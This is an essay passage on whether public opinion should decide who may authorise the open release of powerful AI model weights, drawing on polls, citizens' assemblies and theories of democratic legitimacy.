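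A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and lasts longer. Its members are also chosen largely by lot, but they finish by writing recommendations together. This can produce more detailed proposals than a questionnaire, though it is harder to tell how much each member's opinion changed.

No deliberative poll or assembly appears to have taken up open release. The closest in subject may be Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing, including the legal duties of companies that develop or use these systems. The law doesn't cover generative models like those behind chatbots, so even this event was closer in subject to the Maryland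 survey than to the argument over Kimi K3.

Stanford researchers have also held deliberations on generative AI with technology companies. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one with about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of around 1,000. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that participants in Stanford's forums with Meta on AI chatbots viewed AI more positively after deliberating. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, in a forum whose partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. According to Stanford FSI, participants were open to riskier uses if there were safeguards.

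These companies sell or use the products under discussion and benefit if the public becomes more comfortable with those products. The control groups can show that the discussions changed people's minds, but not that the briefing materials and choice of topics were neutral. A forum on how a chatbot should behave is based on the assumption that the company will release it. Participants who grew more positive about chatbots may still have wanted someone other than the company to approve the next model.

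An assembly in the United States came closer to the question of who should have authority. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes how 40 randomly selected residents of 21 states met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. Most of the residents wanted government agencies and the courts, not the developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. A person could hold that view and still leave the decision on release to the company. But the result suggests that distrust of companies to judge their own conduct persists after people have studied the subject at length.

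In Switzerland, 40 people took part in an assembly on AI in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center lists themes such as education, support for workers who change careers, and labels for human-made work. People who discuss AI at length evidently have many concerns besides who may publish a model, so organizers of an assembly on open release would have to put that question to them directly.

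It is hard to predict which way opinion would move, because participants would learn new reasons both for stricter control and for openness. On Zaller's account, the main benefit would be that people would answer with more of their own reasons in mind. If a discussion led the woman in the earlier example to think of seven of her ten reasons instead of three, she would oppose open release 83% of the time, the same rate as when the pollster mentioned biological weapons. But her answer would depend much less on what the pollster chose to mention.

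## What weight should public preferences carry?

A poll can measure what people want, but it takes a further argument to show that anyone ought to act on it. Even if 60% of respondents wanted a federal agency to have the final say on open release, after spending a weekend studying the subject and answering a fair question, it would not follow that the agency has the right to decide.

### Having authority and seeming to have it

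The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people living under it believe in its authority, whether or not that belief is justified. Polls can measure this perceived legitimacy, but not normative legitimacy, which is an actual right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts normative legitimacy with merely effective authority, which a body has when it claims a right to rule and enough people go along with the claim.

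A release authority could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. If a president took control of model releases by secret order, with no law behind it, and most people admired him and approved, his office would have perceived legitimacy but only a very weak claim to a right to decide. Suppose instead that Congress debated the question for a year and then created an agency with published criteria and a court to hear appeals. If a false rumour then spread that a developer had bribed the agency's head, and most people lost faith in the agency, it would still have as much right to decide as before, though its work would be harder.

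Developers have little perceived legitimacy. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) asked Americans whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. Only 5% thought so, 37% thought not, and 54% didn't know enough to answer. The question was about development, not any kind of release. The answers also don't show that developers have no right to publish their models, since unpopularity doesn't take away a right.

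People's beliefs may have some bearing on who has the right to decide. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. Many Americans seem to believe that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. If so, it is hard to justify leaving release decisions to developers on grounds that Americans would accept. On Beetham's view, that counts against the developers' authority, even if nobody has ever asked the public about open release.

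### Wanting a result and wanting a decision-maker

A person can have one preference about whether a model is openly released and another about who decides. One person may hope that a company keeps its weights private and think that the decision belongs to the company. Another may want the government to decide and hope that it allows the release.

The December 2025 Fox News poll found much more agreement on how AI should be developed than on who should oversee it. According to Balara, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but no more than 28% chose any one overseer. If a pollster had asked only about caution, a politician could have taken the answer as support for whichever regulator he already preferred.

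Preferences about who decides bear more directly on release authority than preferences about whether models are released. Someone who cares only about the outcome has a reason to support whichever body will deliver it, and to switch to another if that body changes its position. An authority can't depend on such support, because it will eventually make a decision that most people dislike.

A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters came close to asking whether the public wants to decide for itself. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported for the news site Semafor that voters in both parties would rather leave AI's future to the public than to Silicon Valley billionaires. Half of those polled thought AI was moving too fast. The question was about AI development, so it doesn't show what voters think about releasing models, openly or otherwise.

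The sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. He ran for Congress this year and lost, after a political fund that OpenAI's president helped to finance spent more than $7.6 million against him. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the organisation has raised $10 million and is called Who Decides, which is close to the poll's own question. The comparison also favours the public, because few people want billionaires in charge and every respondent is a member of the public. Voters who agreed may have had in mind a referendum, an act of Congress, or just politicians who listen to the public.

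The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they care about. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found something similar among 3,008 registered voters in early summer. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named it as one of their top two issues. Since 25% expected extinction and did not name AI, about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction prioritized AI (2/27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4/73). These numbers are so small that there could easily be no real difference.

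Preferences held this weakly may still deserve weight, because how much people care about a decision can differ from how much it matters to them. Someone who never thinks about biological weapons has as much to lose from one as anybody else. So a few thousand programmers who care passionately about open models don't necessarily have a better claim than millions who hardly think about them.

### Wide access and democratic control

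Companies that publish their models often call this "democratising AI". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, or influence over how society governs it. An open release spreads use and development, but not influence over the decision to release, which the company has already made.

These aims can conflict. If the public doesn't want a certain model to be widely available, democratic control over AI means restricting access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery tool that would be useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers but that others could use to design poisons. Society could let a few licensed people operate the tool and still share the medicines with everyone. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* uses the example of a toy kit containing uranium.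 Selling it in every shop would give families access to nuclear material without giving them a vote on whether to sell it.

Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended publishing its image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was also unelected, and it made an irreversible decision on everyone's behalf. Seger and colleagues point out that Mostaque defended openness as a way to spread control but did not address who should make such a decision.

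They argue that democratic control takes precedence because wide access is valuable only if it fits the interests and values of the people who live with the result. This seems too strong if it means that access is good only because the public approves of it. A hospital that runs an open model to keep its patients' records private benefits from it whatever the majority thinks. They also define legitimacy as acceptance that the decision-making process was fair and well-considered. This is a demanding form of perceived legitimacy, but a good public relations campaign could still produce it. Neither problem affects the basic distinction, so someone who cites democracy as a reason for open release still has to explain why the developer should make that choice.

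### The people who bear the risk

The most obvious reason to give the public a say is that the public is in danger. Philosophers call the underlying idea the all-affected principle. Applied to open release, the argument runs:

1. If a decision may affect a person's important interests, she should have some influence over it.
2. The open release of a very powerful model may affect almost everyone's important interests, since anyone can misuse the model and nobody can recall it.
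3. Therefore, almost everyone should have some influence over whether such a release goes ahead.

The conclusion is fairly modest, since "some influence" might mean a vote or just a regulator that has to hear objections and answer them. The argument also depends on the model being dangerous, so it gives the public no claim over a small translation program.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of the principle's appeal to its simplicity, but using it to decide who gets a vote is complicated. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. A shopkeeper in Lagos may never feel any effect if the developer keeps the weights private, but criminals may empty her bank account if it publishes them. One would have to know the result of the vote before knowing who could vote. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, concludes that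 the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Since almost any decision could lead to almost anything, this comes close to giving everyone on Earth a vote on everything.

That result is awkward for most laws, such as a town's parking rules, but it is nearly accurate for the open release of a powerful model.

An American poll can't represent everyone at risk from an openly released model, because the United States has only about 4% of the world's population. People in other countries may want something else. In the seven-country experiment, the preference for safety over innovation was much weaker in India than in the United States. If an American majority stops the release of a free model that Indian businesses would have used, it decides for people who had no say. A Chinese company that publishes a dangerous model likewise makes a decision for Americans without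 their say.

Goodin doesn't expect a world electorate, so he suggests a second-best solution of limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. An American regulator could apply this by giving harms and benefits abroad the same weight as those at home, even though foreigners can't vote for the president who appoints its head. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* narrows the principle to people's essential interests in developing themselves and determining their own lives. Exposure to a biological weapon would certainly affect those interests, but a hobbyist's disappointment probably would not. The paper also treats the principle as a standard for judging institutions rather than a blueprint for them.

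There is little reason to expect voters to share their power willingly. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin recalls that before the Great Reform Act of 1832, a radical British newspaper predicted that middle-class men would help workers get the vote once they had it themselves. The middle-class men did not help, because each new voter would make their own votes count for less.

The principle has a second weakness, even within one country. If people deserve influence because they have interests at stake, those with more at stake would seem to deserve more influence. A start-up that builds its product on open models could then claim a larger say than a retired teacher, and a firm that sells closed models could claim an even larger one. So the argument supports including everyone but gives no reason to count everyone equally.

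### An equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano offers an explanation. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State*, grounds democracy in public equality, the idea that institutions should treat citizens as equals in a way that the citizens can see for themselves. An argument along his lines would be:

1. The interests of all citizens matter equally.
2. Citizens disagree about how to balance the benefits of powerful AI against its dangers, and each of them tends to see the question from his own position.
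3. They must nevertheless live with a common decision, because nobody can publish a model for half the country.
4. If one group's judgment always prevails, everyone else can see that the institution does not treat them as equals.
5. Therefore, citizens should settle the question together, with an equal say.

A developer would probably dispute the third premise. Companies do many things that affect the whole country, and citizens don't normally vote on them. A publisher, for example, doesn't need the public's permission to print a novel that changes how people think. On this view, the decision to release a model belongs to the company that made it, and citizens have no share in it.

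The reply depends on who bears the risk. People who dislike a novel can choose not to read it, but an attack that uses a released model to shut down a hospital's computers may harm patients who have never used AI. An action that exposes others to serious harm without their agreement is not a private matter, which is why a company can't decide by itself to store explosives next to a school. The argument therefore works for the most dangerous models and weakens as the danger falls. Someone has to decide which models are dangerous enough for it to apply, and the developer is a poor choice for that decision too.

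Citizens can have an equal say without a referendum on every model. Christiano accepts a division of labour in modern states, in which citizens choose the broad aims of policy while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Under this division, citizens would decide how much risk is worth taking for cheaper and more open AI, and leave the test results to officials and experts.

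### Mistaken voters and frightened ones

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors slept through the evidence and convicted the defendant anyway, their verdict would have no authority over him. Brennan argues that people likewise have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made by an incompetent electorate, and he would consider giving more power to the better informed. Someone who has never heard of model weights seems to be in much the same position as those jurors when asked who should decide on their release.

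In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how people judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind and neglect its probability when the outcome is vivid enough. A news story about an AI system breaking into a company could therefore increase support for blocking model releases by far more than the evidence justifies. Sunstein wants officials to respect people's values but not their factual errors, and he relies on cost-benefit analysis to separate the two.

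The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks experts often mistake reasonable public concerns for errors. In a 1987 article in *Science*, he compared how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people also considered whether a risk was voluntary, familiar and controllable, and whether it could kill many people at once. Slovic regarded these as legitimate concerns that the experts' figures left out. In 2006 he joined Dan Kahan and others in a reply to Sunstein, arguing that people's fears often express their values, and that dismissing them as blunders lets experts pass off their own values as science.

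An open release of a very powerful model would do badly on all of Slovic's criteria. People don't choose the exposure, the danger is new, nobody can end it, and the worst possible harm is very large. A person who knew the experts' best estimate of the risk could reasonably want more caution than the experts do.

But this reply applies only to value judgments. If people want to block a model's release because they mistakenly think it can launch nuclear missiles by itself, their preference deserves little weight until someone has corrected the mistake.

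Brennan's jury analogy also fits direct votes better than elections. Landa and Pevnick (2019) concede that representative democracy lets some citizens rule over others, but defend it as a special form of rule by the competent, because well-designed elections and offices can produce especially capable policymakers without disqualifying anyone from voting. That description is generous to Congress, which still has no law on releases, but the argument does show that voters could have the last word without understanding AI, as long as they can remove representatives who handle it badly. Elections also make it harder for a small group to capture a power and keep it for its own benefit. This advantage doesn't depend on anybody's expertise, and it matters here because authority over AI releases would be valuable to such a group.

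### Rights that a majority may not override

Some decisions don't belong to the majority, even a well-informed one. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley objects to the idea that democracy means finding out what most people value and organising everyone's life around it. Christians in a mostly Christian country have no right to make their neighbours go to church. Majorities have supported much worse. In March 1942, the National Opinion Research Center found that 59% of Americans approved of moving Japanese Americans who were US citizens away from the Pacific coast, a policy for which Congress apologised in 1988.

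Researchers and developers can claim a right to publish against a ban on open release, even if the public supports the ban. There is a precedent for applying this right to software. In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of strong encryption programs much as it controlled weapons, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, treating his source code as a form of expression, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

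Source code is more like expression than model weights are. Programmers read code to see how another programmer solved a problem, but nobody reads 2.8 trillion numbers for their meaning, and a person who downloads them gets a working machine. The right to inquire is harder to set aside, because scientists can learn things from examining weights that they can't learn through a company's app. A government could meet part of this claim by giving researchers secure access to a model that it won't let the developer publish. But the government would then choose the researchers, and it might not choose its critics.

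Even strong rights have exceptions for serious harm to other people, so the objection doesn't rule out every restriction on open release. It means that a court reviewing a ban should ask the government for evidence of a specific danger and for a restriction no broader than that danger requires. A poll in which 80% of people supported the ban would add nothing to the government's case. Christiano's argument leads to a similar limit, since a majority that took away a minority's basic liberties would no longer be treating the minority as equals.

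### Rules that people will follow

Governments may also have a practical reason to follow public preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that regulation in line with what citizens want is more likely to win their compliance and trust, and so to achieve its purpose. For open release, the reasoning would be:

1. People are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences.
2. Rules about open release can work only if people comply with them.
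3. Therefore, a government that wants its rules to work has a reason to follow people's preferences.

Lundgren and Tallberg take the first premise from earlier research. Their experiment measured what people prefer, not whether they obey. One book they cite, Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), also supports a somewhat different conclusion. Tyler found that Chicago residents obeyed the law largely because they regarded the authorities as legitimate. That belief depended more on whether the authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted. If the same is true of AI, a government would gain more from choosing a decision-maker and procedure that people accept than from making the decisions people want.

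It is also unclear whose compliance matters. Millions of drivers have to cooperate for a speed limit to work, but a rule on open release depends mostly on a few dozen developers and hosting companies, which respond to fines whether or not the public likes the rule.

In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to selected researchers, to prevent misuse, but Seger and colleagues note that the weights were on a public file-sharing network a week later. Restricting the model after that would have required thousands of strangers not to copy it. The people most likely to copy a leaked model are programmers who favour openness, and the general public's approval of a restriction does nothing to stop them. Public support probably matters more for keeping the restriction in force after the next election.

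The argument from compliance is about perceived legitimacy. A government could gain compliance by using advertising to change people's preferences instead of following them, but this would give it no better right to decide. In its review of opinion research, GovAI observes that public opinion will shape both where AI policy should go and where it will go. Compliance is relevant to where it will go.

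### The case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that the public needs a larger part in such decisions at all. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people should take part more directly in more decisions about AI. He has five objections:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't respond to any real need for legitimation.
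- It duplicates institutions that already exist.
- Participation uses a lot of resources, and this leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, and so creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that its supporters care about.

Developers publish new models every few weeks. If each one needed several days of public discussion, the participants would tend to be people with time to spare, and the discussions would take effort away from subjects that many people care about more, such as housing or schools.

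The claim that nothing here needs legitimation is much less convincing, because a government that forbids a release is using coercion, which requires justification on most accounts of legitimacy. The claim may still hold for how a company designs a chatbot that people are free to ignore. The duplication argument has also weakened in the United States since 2022. The Trump administration now controls access to the most advanced models without a new law from Congress, so there is little democratic governance of releases to duplicate.

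In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to general scepticism about democratising AI. They identify eight "traps", which are arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions. They also accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

Himmelreich's own proposal, which may be more useful than his objections, is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding participation on top of them. For a body that approves models, this could mean publishing its criteria, explaining each decision, and answering to a committee of elected representatives. These steps wouldn't require the public to study AI, and they would address much of the current problem in Washington.

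### Polls, laws, consultations and panels

Public preferences can influence a decision in several ways, and polls have the least authority of these. A respondent who chooses "a federal agency" knows that nothing will happen as a result, and she might think harder if something would. In a survey of 1,000 American adults, each respondent represents about 260,000 people, who didn't choose her and can't replace her or the pollster who decided what to ask. John Locke thought that nobody could come under another's political power without consenting to it, at least tacitly, but people whom no pollster ever called have not consented even tacitly to being represented by a poll.

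In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) refers to a distinction between policy that corresponds to people's preferences and policy that people can influence. A dictator who always obeyed opinion polls would make policy correspond perfectly to his subjects' preferences, but they would have no power, because he could stop obeying the polls at any time.

Polls are still valuable as evidence. Lafont also cites research showing that politicians badly misjudge what their constituents want. A good poll can correct them, but a bad one makes the mistake worse. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks an AI survey by Blue Rose Research for using leading questions and false choices to find out which messages would move voters towards Democratic candidates. ITIF has a side in this debate, but it is right that surveys that test messages, though they can help a campaign decide what to say,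 are poor evidence of what people thought beforehand.

Legislation gives public preferences force because voters can remove lawmakers, and laws bind companies and apply to everyone in advance. But legislators may also ignore what most people want. Gioino compares AI with guns. Background checks for gun buyers have close to 90% support in both parties, yet Congress rarely acts, and people usually blame lobbying. A coalition of 55 organisations helped pass New York's RAISE Act, which suggests how much work it takes to turn a widespread but mild preference into law. Legislatures are also too slow to judge individual models, so they are better suited to choosing the release authority and setting how much risk it should accept.

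Public consultation lets people give reasons, which a poll does not, and a hospital or a security researcher may tell officials something they had missed. But the participants select themselves, as they did in the NTIA's consultation on open weights. Seger and colleagues think this may leave the results of such exercises with only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.

Citizens' panels are designed to avoid both self-selection and ignorance. The political scientist James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, argues that a random sample of people who have studied and discussed an issue can show what the whole public would think under good conditions. Seger and colleagues are optimistic about such panels and suggest that AI companies could delegate some decisions to them.

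The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving a panel the power to decide. She argues that its members learn things that others haven't, so by the end they no longer think like the rest of the public. Other people therefore can't assume that the panel decided as they would have. If its decision is final, they have to defer blindly to strangers they never chose and can't remove. Lafont calls this a shortcut because it means persuading a few hundred people instead of the public.

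Lafont seems to be right to object to citizen panels that decide, at least when nobody can reverse the decision. Fishkin's supporters can answer that citizens already defer to juries, but a jury applies a law that elected representatives made, whereas a panel with release authority might have to decide for itself what counts as too dangerous. Lafont does not object to panels that advise, or that challenge a policy and make the rest of the public think about it.

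Advisory panels have the opposite weakness, because the authority can ignore their advice. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a forum essay, argues that most such exercises are superficial and can create an appearance of equality without changing anything. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes "Democracy Levels", a framework with milestones for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic control. This would make it harder for a company to present a discussion forum as shared power. A legislature could also require the release authority to reply publicly to a panel's recommendation before it acts. The panel would then have influence, while someone accountable to voters would still make the decision.

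### When the public says no and the experts say yes

Suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of its most powerful model. Independent reviewers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 50,000 people, which is an expected toll of five deaths. They also expect the model to save 20 lives through faster medical research, so they judge it safe enough to release. A well-designed poll then finds that 60% of Americans want the government to block the release.

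People could have at least three reasons for this answer. Some may believe that an attack is far more likely, with a chance of perhaps 1 in 100. That would mean 500 expected deaths, and if the chance were that high, they would be right to oppose the release.

Others may accept the reviewers' estimate but think a single disaster that kills 50,000 people is much worse than 50,000 separate deaths, because it could also destroy a city or start a war. If they count it as ten times worse, the five expected deaths count as 50, more than the 20 lives saved.

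A third group may distrust the reviewers. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the company has influenced the review and that the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall chance of an attack is then

0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.00109

which comes to about 55 expected deaths.

All these people give the pollster the same answer, but the authority should respond to them differently. If the reviewers are competent, the first group is wrong about a fact. The authority owes them an explanation, but it should not block the model because of their mistake. A deliberative poll could show whether opposition falls once people have questioned the reviewers.

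The second group is not mistaken. When reviewers call a model "safe enough", they combine a measurement with a judgment about how much danger is acceptable, and they have no special authority over that judgment. Citizens should make it through their representatives, preferably before any particular model is ready. If Congress has already set a limit and this model meets it, the authority should allow the release despite the poll, since the company was entitled to rely on the law. The majority can then campaign for a stricter limit, which would be an adequate remedy for most products but comes too late for a model that has already been openly released.

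The third group's complaint is about the institution. A second review by people with no connection to the company could address it, especially if both sets of reviewers published their reasoning, but telling the group to trust the experts would not.

A poll with a single question can't show which group is the largest, so it is a poor basis for a permanent veto, but it might justify a delay. If the authority postpones an open release for three months, the company can still publish the model afterwards, whereas nobody can undo a release. If the 20 lives are those the model would save in its first year, a three-month delay would lead to about five deaths, as many as the reviewers expected the release itself to cause. Campaigners would also have a strong incentive to commission a slanted poll to trigger a delay, so the law should rely on a panel or an official survey with wording that both sides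 have accepted.

If the positions were reversed, and a majority wanted an open release that the reviewers considered dangerous, its wishes should count for less. People may accept a risk for themselves, but here they would also be accepting it for the minority who voted against it and for everyone abroad. If voters changed their minds a year later, they could elect a new government, but it could not take the model back.
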